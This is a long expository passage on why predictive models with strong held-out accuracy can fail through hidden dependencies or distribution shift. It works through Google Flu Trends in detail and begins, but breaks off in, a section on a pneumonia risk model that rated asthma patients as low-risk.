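# Accurate predictive models that failed from hidden dependencies or a changing world

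## How predictive models are tested, and what the test assumes

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient will die, how many people in a region have influenza this week, or whether a borrower will stop paying. Statisticians have built such rules with regression since the nineteenth century. Machine learning has added methods with far more adjustable parameters, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Hospitals, banks and weather services use both.

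Before anyone relies on a predictive model, its builders normally test it on cases they did not use to build it. Some models have scored well on this test and then misled their users. Well-known examples include Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, and a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In some cases the accuracy depended on a relation that the model's builders or users had not recognised, called a hidden dependency here, and in others the world that had produced the data changed. A model can score well on the test despite either problem.

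### Fitting a model and holding data back

Model builders start from cases whose outcomes they already know. Each case has inputs $x$ and an outcome, or label, $y$. A fitting procedure adjusts the rule $f$ until $f(x)$ is close to $y$ on those cases. A rule with enough adjustable parts can fit too closely, reproducing chance features of those cases along with any general pattern. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, fitted a weighted sum of very small decision trees to 51 men, some with prostate cancer and some without. The rule made no errors on those men after 86 steps, but even after 400 steps it misclassified 2 of 51 other men.

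Builders of predictive models hold some cases back from fitting so they can test the model on them. They usually split their cases into three sets, one for fitting, a validation set for choosing between candidate models and settings, and a test set that they use once, at the end. They keep the validation and test sets separate because, if they compare fifty candidates, the winner does best on the validation set partly by luck, and its score there tends to overstate how accurate it will be on new cases. When data are scarce, builders use cross-validation instead. They leave out a tenth of the cases, fit the model on the rest, and score it on the tenth they left out, then repeat this with the other tenths and average the scores.

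Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two such tests from his years as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra. Breiman randomly divided 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing. His final decision tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The other project was a forecast of the next day's ozone in Los Angeles. The team fitted its model on the first five years of readings and tested it on the last two. The false alarm rate in the test was too high, and the project failed.

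Held-out accuracy is how well a model predicts cases kept out of the fitting data, normally from the same source and period. An external test uses a place or population that supplied none of the fitting data. A prospective test uses data that did not yet exist when the builders finalized the model. The ozone test was nearly prospective, but the last two years of data were already in the database while the team was working.

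### Correlation, AUC and calibration

A test compares a list of predictions with a list of outcomes. There are several ways to summarize that comparison in one number, and they can lead to sharply different conclusions about the same model.

Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. Suppose the true numbers of cases in four successive weeks were 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the forecasts were 12, 13, 14 and 15. Computing the correlation starts with subtracting each series' average, which leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for both, so the correlation is exactly 1, the highest possible value. Yet the forecast was ten cases too high every week, and six times the true number in the first, so anyone who used it to order vaccine would have bought far too much.

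For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Like correlation, the AUC ignores the level of the predictions. Halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

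A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that among patients it assigns a 20% risk of death, about 20% die. If only 100 of 1,000 such patients die, the predicted risk was twice the actual rate, even if the model ranked the patients well. A calibrated model can still fail to distinguish between patients. In a hospital where 10% of patients die, a rule that assigns everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and doctors can't use it to decide whom to treat first.

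### The assumption of a single distribution

All these scores, when they come from held-out cases, depend on the assumption that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Breiman called this the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic prediction. Random splitting makes the test cases resemble the cases used to fit the model, but it doesn't make either set resemble the cases on which people will later use the model.

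Efron showed how much a model's measured error rate can depend on how the data are split. He had readings of 6,033 genes from 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, and divided the men at random into two halves, one to fit a model and one to test it. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, made one error on the 51 test cases, or 2%. Across a hundred new random splits, the most common result was two errors. Then he put the men with the lowest ID numbers in the fitting half and those with the highest in the test half, keeping the same balance of patients and controls. The random forest now made 12 errors, or 24%. He guesses that the ID numbers follow the order in which the men entered the study and that small differences of method crept in over time. A random split puts early and late entrants in both halves, so it hides any such drift. Efron adds that he would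 worry about recommending the prediction rule with the 2% error rate to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

Some notation makes the gap exact. Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the fitting data and $Q$ the distribution at the time and place of use. Let $L(y, f(x))$ be the loss on one case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected losses are

$$R_P(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy, \qquad R_Q(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,q(x,y)\,dx\,dy.$$

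The average loss on held-out cases is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$, but the model's expected loss in use is $R_Q(f)$. The two are equal for every model only if $P=Q$. Each distribution comes from a data-generating process, which is everything that determines which cases get recorded and what values they take, including the people who act on those cases. A distribution shift is a difference in that process between fitting and use.

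One can factor the joint distribution as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ is how common each sort of case is, and $p(y\mid x)$ is how often the outcome occurs in cases of that sort. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the literature using half a dozen names for the same thing and proposed standard ones, which depend on the factor that moves:

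- In covariate shift, $q(x)\neq p(x)$ while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. The mix of cases changes and the relation holds.
- In concept shift, $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ while $q(x)=p(x)$. The same inputs now go with different outcomes. When the relation changes over time the common name is concept drift, though some writers, Efron among them, stretch that name to cover any change of distribution.
- Prior probability shift needs the opposite factoring, $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The outcome becomes commoner or rarer while $p(x\mid y)$ stays put, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms remain the same.

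A model can lose accuracy under covariate shift even though the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a model might be wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of those 65 or older. If 80% of patients in the source data are under 65, its error rate there is 8%. At a hospital where 70% of patients are 65 or older, its error rate is 15.5%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the total change in the same spirit. Write $Z_P(x)$ for the average loss on cases with inputs $x$ under $P$, and $Z_Q(x)$ for the same under $Q$. Then

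$$R_Q-R_P=\big(E_Q[Z_P]-E_P[Z_P]\big)+E_Q[Z_Q-Z_P].$$

The bracket is the part due to a new mix of cases, and the last term is the part due to a new relation. Both are averages, so they can hide larger losses in some groups. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for hospital readmission that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. Even with such a small overall drop, accuracy could fall enough in some subgroup of patients to harm them.

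The relation $p(y\mid x)$ can also move without any change in the underlying biology or economics. Suppose the outcome depends on $x$ and on something unrecorded, $u$. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_u p(y\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x),$$

and a change in how $u$ goes with $x$ will alter the left-hand side even if $p(y\mid x,u)$ is a fixed law. This is why *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the relation as prevalent in tables of records, where important variables are often missing. In image recognition a picture of a cat keeps its label wherever it turns up, so there the mix of cases is usually what changes.

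Both factors can change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that case aside because they considered it rarer than the others and, in 2012, too hard to solve. Their claim that it is rarer is doubtful. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the everyday example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign brings in customers of a new kind who also behave differently. Months later, when the company knows who left, it finds that its model predicted poorly for the new customers.

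### A proxy that wins the test

A held-out test can pick the wrong model even when it is run correctly. In an invented example, a packing plant wants to detect bruised apples, and half its apples are bruised. A firmness gauge is right for 85% of apples, at this plant and at any other. Crate colour is right for 95%, because the farm at the end of the bumpiest road happens to use green crates, so a held-out test at this plant would favour crate colour. Crate colour is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, and the relationship between the two can change. At a second plant, where half the apples are also bruised, farms use crates of any colour and the proxy is right only 50% of the time.

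On 1,000 held-out apples from the first plant, the crate rule gets about 950 right and the gauge about 850. Anyone who selects by held-out accuracy will choose the crate rule. On 1,000 apples from the second plant, the crate rule gets about 500 right and the gauge still gets about 850. A larger test set from the first plant would make the selection of the crate rule more certain, even though it is the worse choice for the second plant.

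The model still fails at the second plant if it is given both readings. Assume that the two readings err independently, and equally often on bruised and sound apples. At the first plant, the crate is right and the gauge wrong for $0.95\times0.15=14.25\%$ of all apples, while the gauge is right and the crate wrong for $0.05\times0.85=4.25\%$. The most accurate rule there follows the crate reading whenever the two disagree, with a stated probability of 77%. At the second plant, the crate is right in only 15% of these disagreements. When the two readings agree there, the stated probability is 99% but the real one is 85%. The model is therefore both less accurate and poorly calibrated at the second plant, and no score from the first plant showed that this would happen.

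### Three questions, and the exchange between Breiman and Cox

A held-out test addresses only what we will observe if nothing changes. People tend to read its accuracy figure as also showing what we will observe elsewhere or later, and what will happen if we act on the prediction. For another hospital or another year, the relevant quantity is $R_Q$, which an external or prospective test measures for one particular $Q$.

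Acting on a prediction may also change the process that made the prediction accurate. Another difficulty is confounding, in which two variables are linked because a third affects both, or because treatment depends on one of them. Patients who have had many X-rays may develop more cancer partly because doctors X-ray people they already suspect are ill. A count of past X-rays could then predict cancer well, even in new hospitals and later years, and still give a wrong idea of how much cancer doing fewer X-rays would prevent.

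The 2001 debate over Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" had already raised these questions. Statisticians in the first culture, which Breiman put at 98% of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produces the data and estimate its coefficients. Those in the second treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman wanted statisticians to take up the second approach, and he wrote that "predictive accuracy on test sets is the criterion for how good the model is."

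Breiman had good reasons to judge models by their predictive accuracy. The customary checks on an assumed formula were weak. In a simulated problem with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. He also reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, the standard medical method, was wrong for 17.4%, so it had extracted little from the data, which nobody would have known without measuring its predictive accuracy. A random forest was wrong for 12.3%. Breiman added that accurate models generally have to be complex, a claim that *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes.

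Breiman drew a stronger conclusion from such results, that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. This is sound for weak models, since one that barely beats a trivial rule deserves little trust about causes. But it fails for the apples, because crate colour is the most important input at the first plant by any measure based on prediction and has nothing to do with how apples bruise. Breiman himself had noticed that many different models can reach nearly the same test error, and models with equal held-out scores can behave differently outside the test setting.

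In his published comment, David Cox, a British statistician who had introduced one of the standard models for survival times, questioned the assumption that new cases will resemble the old data. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical method may be best when the new situation is directly similar to the old one, as in short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood warnings. Even there, he wanted to know how stable the predictor was and how often it would need recalibrating. "However, much prediction is not like this," he continued. "Often the prediction is under quite different conditions from the data". He gave one example about the future, how the British epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (the human form of "mad cow" disease) would progress, and one about the effect of an intervention, what a 10% cut in medical X-rays would do to the number of cancers in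 the United States. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it. For such cases, he recommended a model that combines the available data with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He disagreed with Cox about how much of statistics such cases make up, and complained that Cox gave algorithmic methods no role beyond short-term forecasting.

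The agreement is less complete than it looks, because Breiman introduced Cox's examples as cases where "there is not enough data on which to base predictions". That treats changed conditions as a problem that more data would solve. More data from the second plant would solve the problem with the apples, but a million more examples from the first would leave the crate rule in place.

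## Google Flu Trends: search counts that drifted from influenza rates

Google Flu Trends was a free public service that used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008, extended it to more than two dozen countries, and closed it in 2015. It was meant to provide estimates sooner than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC collects weekly reports from a network of doctors on the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 37.8 °C with a cough or sore throat and no known cause. It publishes these figures one to two weeks late. People often search for their symptoms while they are ill at home, so Google could produce an estimate with a delay of about a day.

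Before launch, the model passed a test on data from a season later than its training data, with an average correlation of 0.97. After launch, its estimates almost entirely missed the first wave of a pandemic in spring 2009 and were more than double the CDC's figure in January 2013.

### From 50 million queries to one coefficient

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. They counted how often people in each state submitted each of the 50 million most common US queries, week by week, between 2003 and 2008. A query was an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted separately. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week, so that Google's growth would not look like an epidemic.

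The model predicted the percentage of doctor visits each week that were for influenza-like illness, as reported by the CDC for each of nine regions. The CDC supplied no figures outside the influenza season, so there were 128 weeks of data per region between September 2003 and March 2007 for choosing search queries and fitting the model.

A program then scored each query separately, without any information about which queries were related to influenza. In each region, it fitted a line relating the query to the CDC's figures for 96 of the 128 weeks, then correlated the line's estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32. It did this four times, so that every week was used once for testing. Across nine regions, this produced 36 correlations per query, which were averaged after a standard transformation to give the query's score. The whole search fitted 450 million models.

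To decide how many queries to keep, the team added them up from the top of the ranking and checked the fit on held-out weeks. The fit was best with 45 queries and dropped steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". Queries about high school basketball were also in the top 100. Both subjects are popular in the months when influenza is common.

The final model has one input. Let $Q(t)$ be the share of all searches in week $t$ that belong to the 45 queries, and $I(t)$ the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. Then

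$$\operatorname{logit} I(t)=a\,\operatorname{logit} Q(t)+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The team fitted the single coefficient $a$ to 1,152 points pooled from all nine regions. Because $Q(t)$ is a plain sum, a popular query that tracks influenza loosely affects it more than a rare query that tracks influenza closely.

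The team set aside 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, for the final test and did not use them in any earlier step. The correlation averaged 0.97 across the nine regions and was 0.92 in the worst region. Preliminary versions of the model also ran live during the winter of 2007–08, and the team sent the results to the CDC every week. This was a better test than most models get, because it used later data and was partly prospective.

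Ginsberg and his co-authors warned that "panic and concern among healthy individuals" during a pandemic might cause a surge in searches and exaggerated estimates, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could do the same. They said the system was not meant to replace ordinary surveillance.

Google Flu Trends also predicted doctor visits for influenza-like illness rather than influenza itself, and many people with a fever and a cough have some other infection. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared Google's estimates for 2003 to 2008 with CDC data. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with doctor visits for influenza-like illness, but 0.72 with the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for influenza. The CDC's own figures for doctor visits had a correlation of 0.85 with the laboratory results. Some accuracy was therefore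 lost in using searches to estimate doctor visits, and some in using doctor visits to estimate infections.

### What chance can do with 50 million candidates

Picking the best of 50 million candidates invites lucky matches, and a short calculation gives an idea of how lucky. Suppose that none of the queries had anything to do with influenza and every series of counts was random noise. For a noise series with $n$ independent weeks, the correlation $r$ with the CDC's figures varies by chance in a known way, because

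$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

follows Student's $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. With $n=128$, about one noise series in 50 million exceeds $t=5.85$, which corresponds to $r=0.46$. The best of 50 million useless queries would therefore reach a correlation of roughly 0.46.

The 128 weeks of influenza data are not independent, because the illness rises and falls slowly and each week looks much like the one before. A query that also changes slowly can match a whole winter by chance. If the 128 weeks are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the threshold becomes $t=9.1$, and the best query with no real link to influenza would reach a correlation of about 0.91. The finished model's average correlation on the weeks used to fit it was 0.90.

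The comparison exaggerates the danger of chance matches. A query had to score well in nine regions at once, and Ginsberg and his co-authors pointed out that a random query is much less likely to do that than to fit one region. Many of the 50 million queries also resemble each other, so there were fewer than 50 million separate chances for a false match.

A query that matched the CDC's figures by chance from 2003 to 2007 has no tendency to match them the following winter. If the 45 queries had been noise, a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions in 2007–08 would have been extremely unlikely, so the later test is good evidence that the earlier match wasn't pure chance.

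The test on the 2007–08 season could not rule out queries that only follow the calendar. Interest in high school basketball rises every winter, as influenza does, and it rose again in 2007–08, so a query like this can pass a test on any number of later winters. Only influenza in summer, or a winter with hardly any, would separate the searches people make because they have influenza from those they make because it is winter. All the outbreaks between 2003 and 2008 were seasonal, and the CDC figures used for fitting and testing stopped at the end of each season. The final 45 queries did not include basketball, but they did include searches for bronchitis and cough medicine, which also follow winter as well as influenza.

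### Spring 2009: too low

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States and spread through the spring and summer. That September, Google replaced its model with one fitted to the same seasons plus the first months of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues, who also worked at Google and the CDC, compared the two models in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). The errors below are root mean square errors, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points of doctor visits.

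| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: error | Updated model: correlation | Updated model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |

The original model's correlation fell sharply in the first wave. In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.916 but the error nearly tripled, because the estimates rose and fell at the right times but were far too low. Google fitted the updated model to the first-wave weeks, so its correlation of 0.945 for that wave doesn't test its predictions.

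The mix of queries in the original model suggests what happened. Queries about complications of influenza, such as the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the search volume, those about related diseases such as strep throat 16%, and those about antibiotics 12%. Only 8% came from queries about symptoms of influenza itself. During the pandemic, people searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than they would have in an ordinary winter with as many doctor visits. An estimate from the single query "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures, while estimates from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them.

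The model therefore had a hidden dependency on influenza bringing the usual number of winter complications, or at least the usual number of searches about them. Cook and her co-authors add that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. The CDC's figures may also have shifted, because people went to the doctor with milder illness than usual in the first weeks of the pandemic. The model's error was a case of concept drift under any of these explanations.

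In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured the size of each outbreak by adding up how far each week's share of visits for influenza-like illness exceeded the normal level for the time of year. For the spring wave nationally, this excess was 10.3 in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's original estimates. In New York City, which had its worst outbreak of the decade, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, but Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%.

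Olson and colleagues disagree with Cook's team about the correlation, though. They report an $R^2$, the square of the correlation, of 0.91 for the first wave nationally, while Cook's correlation of 0.29 gives an $R^2$ of 0.08. The two teams used different weeks. Cook's team started a month earlier and left out two weeks around the beginning of May, when the news was full of swine flu. Olson's team included those two weeks. Doctor visits jumped then, and searches may have jumped too, which would be enough to produce a high correlation over such a short period. I would not read much into either number. Both teams found that the estimates were too low, and a health official in New York needed to know the actual level of flu.

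The updated model used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 were in both versions. Queries about influenza symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume, and those about complications 6%. In the autumn wave, the new model followed the national figures closely, estimating a peak of 7.1% when the CDC reported 7.7%. Its estimates for New York City, however, peaked three weeks too early.

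### 2011 to 2013: too high

The second failure took longer to attract attention. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's national estimate was above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% of visits and the CDC found 1.74%. The estimate was 65% too high, but few people noticed because influenza was mild that winter and the absolute difference was small. A year later, in the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC found 4.52%.

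Olson and colleagues found that the excess in Google's estimates over the whole 2012–13 season was 2.68 times the excess in the surveillance data. In Google's estimates, the season was by far the most severe in more than a decade, while the CDC called it moderately severe. The weekly estimates still correlated closely with the surveillance data ($R^2$ = 0.90) because they were too high by a nearly constant factor, which hardly affects a correlation.

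Google's engineers have said they cared most about when the season started and peaked, and less about its size. Google's estimates for 2012–13 also failed by that standard. According to Olson and colleagues, they crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early and peaked three weeks too late.

### Media attention or a changed search engine

To explain the error, Google suggested in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) that heavy news coverage of a bad season had led worried people to search for influenza when they did not have it. Ginsberg and his co-authors had warned about this kind of panic. There was some support for the explanation, since Google saw more influenza-related searches in early 2013 than ever before, according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* (2013). The engineers also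 knew that publicity could affect how often people searched for a query. When the service launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the queries in the model, and searches for it rose immediately.

They had written a filter to remove such surges. They designed it to detect sharp spikes, because most spikes caused by news last three to seven days, so it missed a surge that lasted all winter.

Copeland and colleagues also recalculated the worst week with other models. The live model, fitted in 2009, gave 10.56%, and the same formula refitted to data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21%. Old fitting data therefore account for about 2.4 of the 6 points of error, so refitting every year would not have prevented the failure. The elastic net, a regression method that gives each query its own coefficient and keeps the coefficients small, gave 5.82%. They present this method as a separate remedy from damping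 the media spikes. If the two are separate, much of the error came from adding up queries by volume, which let a few popular queries inflate the total regardless of why they were popular.

Lazer and colleagues doubt the media explanation because it doesn't account for 2011–12, when the estimates were already far too high without a comparable scare. They also think it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009, when the model did relatively well. Google published a chart of news volume against error to support its account, but the news line seems to begin only in 2010, so it omits both earlier scares.

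They put more weight on changes that Google made to its search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest related search terms alongside its results, so someone who looked up influenza might see a suggestion to look up treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Either change would produce more influenza-related searches for the same amount of illness. The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Searches for influenza treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors.

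Both sides' evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison with earlier scares is weaker than Lazer and colleagues suggest because the data used to fit the updated model included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. Queries that jumped with the news in those periods would have matched the CDC's figures poorly, so they would have been less likely to be selected. Only the autumn of 2009 is a fair test of how the model handled publicity, and it did well then. The argument from search suggestions couldn't be checked, because nobody outside Google knew which queries were in the model and so nobody could tell whether people had typed them or clicked on them as suggestions.

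The pattern of errors suggests to me that both explanations are partly right. A lasting change in the search engine explains why the estimates were too high in nearly every week for two years, including quiet ones. It explains less well why the overestimate grew from 65% in January 2012 to 134% in January 2013, and alarming news that winter may account for the growth. Google could have tested this by separating the searches that followed a suggestion from those that people typed unprompted. Copeland and colleagues do not discuss changes to the search engine.

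The next season offered a partial test of the explanations, because Google's new model included a correction for media coverage. The estimates improved, but Lazer and colleagues reported that they were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) put the gap at the peak at only 9%. The new model also used the elastic net, so we cannot tell from its improvement which explanation was right.

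### Comparison with last week's figure

A correlation of 0.97 does not show whether a model gives officials better estimates than they could make without it. The CDC's figures are late, but influenza usually changes little in a week or two. In the years after the 2009 update, a regression on older CDC figures and the week of the year had a mean absolute error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. A regression that used both had an error of 0.23, so the searches contained information that the older figures lacked.

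Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tried something simpler still. Their "recency heuristic" predicts that this week's share of doctor visits will equal last week's:

$$p_t=o_{t-1},$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction for week $t$ and $o_{t-1}$ the CDC's figure for the week before. It has nothing to fit. Over all the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The updates did not help Google much by this measure, since its error after the first one was still 0.38.

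The 0.20 comes from a comparison with the CDC's final figures, which were not yet available at the time because the CDC revises its figures as late reports come in. With the figures as first released, for the weeks where those are still available, the errors were 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google. The rule was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. Its estimate for a full week was also available about as early as Google's, because the CDC releases the previous week's figure on Friday and Google completed its weekly estimate on Saturday. However, Google also offered daily estimates earlier in the week, when the latest CDC figure was older.

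Google's estimates were better at showing changes than levels, and Martin and colleagues found a way to use that. They took the CDC's preliminary figure for last week, $c_{t-1}$, and moved it in proportion to the change in Google's estimate $g$:

$$\hat{o}_t=c_{t-1}\left(1+0.65\,\frac{g_t-g_{t-1}}{g_{t-1}}\right).$$

If Google's estimates are too high by a constant factor, that factor cancels in the fractional change from one week to the next. In the worst week, Google's estimate rose 4.5%, from 10.11% to 10.56%. Multiplying that increase by 0.65 gives 2.9%. Raising the previous week's CDC figure of 4.33% by 2.9% gives 4.46%, compared with the CDC's actual figure of 4.52%. Both CDC figures are printed in Google's paper.

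For the peak of the 2012–13 season, this correction turned an estimate that was 74% too high into one 2% too low. Over the three seasons from 2010 to 2013, it reduced the sum of squared errors from 177.4 to 12.1. Using the previous week's preliminary figure alone gave 17.0. The coefficient of 0.65 was estimated from the same three seasons, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But data from 2010 to 2012 alone gave 0.66, so Google could have made the correction before the 2012–13 season, when it was most needed.

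### Simplicity or adaptability

Katsikopoulos and colleagues argued from their comparison that simple rules can beat complex models in a quickly changing situation because simple rules do not overfit the past. They added that people can also understand such rules. Google had responded to its first failure by quadrupling the number of queries in its model, which they regard as the usual mistake.

Jennifer Castle, an econometrician at Oxford, accepts that the rule does well, but argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) that it does so because it adapts, not because it is simple. Predicting the same number every week would be even simpler but useless.

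Her argument concerns sudden shifts in the average level of a series. Suppose the weekly figure is a mean plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean jumps by $\delta$ without anyone noticing. A model with exactly the old mean will be wrong by $\delta$ on average every week until someone refits it. The recency rule will be wrong by $\delta$ on average only in the week of the jump, because its later forecasts start from figures that already include the jump.

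The rule pays for this with extra noise, because last week's figure contains last week's random error as well. Once the jump is over, the expected squared errors are

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2+\delta^2}_{\text{old mean}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{2\sigma^2}_{\text{recency rule}}.$$

The recency rule is therefore better whenever the jump is larger than the ordinary noise ($\delta>\sigma$), and worse in a stable world. This result doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the other model. A complex model that corrects itself with the latest observation would have the same protection against a jump.

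Castle also warned against relying on the recency rule, which lags behind throughout an exponentially growing epidemic and cannot estimate the effect of a policy. The rule also cannot warn of a rise that the CDC has not already recorded, which matters for public health. It is a good standard of comparison for Google Flu Trends, but it could not do what Google was trying to do.

Castle was less convincing on overfitting, which she thinks a modeller can control with very strict significance tests. In her example, testing 10,000 candidate variables at a threshold of one in 10,000 lets in about one irrelevant variable. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) object in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that Google cut 50 million queries to 45 and the model still failed. With 50 million candidates, Castle's threshold would let in about 5,000 irrelevant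 queries. A stricter threshold would exclude queries that correlate with influenza only by chance, but it would not exclude basketball searches, which really do correlate with influenza in winter.

The same reply accepts that adaptability matters, and says the task is to find out which kinds of model suit which situations. It also reports that adding a fraction of the latest week's trend to the rule improved it only slightly. *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* (Ben Taieb and Taylor, 2020) had also objected that one series of influenza figures is too little evidence for a general claim about simple and complex models. It recommends combining forecasts from several models, which has worked well for influenza.

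I think the evidence from Google Flu Trends favors Castle's explanation. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that a two-parameter regression on last week's figure, refitted every week, did about as well as their parameter-free recency rule, and both methods relied on the recent figure. The correction by Martin and colleagues is more complicated than the recency rule, since it also needs Google's query data, yet it had a smaller error. It starts from the recent CDC figure and uses the searches only to estimate the change since then.

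Santillana and his co-authors (2014) proposed a replacement for Google's method that chooses its queries automatically and updates weekly with new CDC figures. ARGO, a 2015 successor that Santillana helped develop, combines recent CDC figures and search counts in one regression that is refitted weekly. When the meaning of a query changes, such a model can reduce that query's coefficient within weeks, but it still needs CDC figures to detect the change.

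### Whether reading the model would have helped

The original Google Flu Trends formula had one coefficient, and anyone who understood logarithms could follow it. The model was still a black box because Google kept the 45 queries secret, along with the 160 or so that replaced them. After what had happened to the query in the *New York Times*, Copeland and colleagues reasonably expected that publishing the list would lead people to search for the queries out of curiosity and spoil the estimates.

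Secrecy made it harder to work out what had gone wrong. Lazer and colleagues found that a file on Google's site labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's results instead. They could confirm this only from an old copy of the site in the Internet Archive, and they tried to reach someone at Google about it without success.

The full list would have helped with the first failure. Even the table of topics that Ginsberg and his co-authors published in 2009 showed that complications had the largest search volume, ahead of remedies, symptoms and influenza itself. An epidemiologist who read that table could have asked whether a new virus arriving in May would lead people to search for bronchitis as often as a winter one, though there is no guarantee that anyone would have. Ginsberg and his co-authors did look at the queries and found them reassuring. They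 wrote that if the top queries had seemed entirely unrelated to influenza, this would have been a sign that the method was invalid, but all 45 had some connection with influenza.

The list of queries might have misled anyone trying to foresee the second failure, because the updated model's queries look much more sensible than the original's. They are mostly about fever and the early signs of influenza, and 72% contain the word "flu", compared with 14% before. But healthy people also search for "flu" after watching the news, and a search engine is likely to suggest such queries to someone who has just looked up a cough. The list was drawn up in 2009, so it could not show how many people would make these searches for either reason in 2012.

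Every week the CDC published a figure for a week that Google had already estimated, and for two years Google's estimate was nearly always higher. Comparing the two would have revealed the problem during the winter of 2011–12, a year before it made the news.

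## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others. The rule matched the data, but a hospital that followed it could have sent home patients who needed intensive care. The team noticed the rule and decided not to use its most accurate model, a neural network, on patients, so the fault harmed nobody.

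Google Flu Trends lost accuracy because people's searches changed after launch. With the pneumonia models, hospitals would have caused the change themselves by acting on the predictions.

### The project and its records

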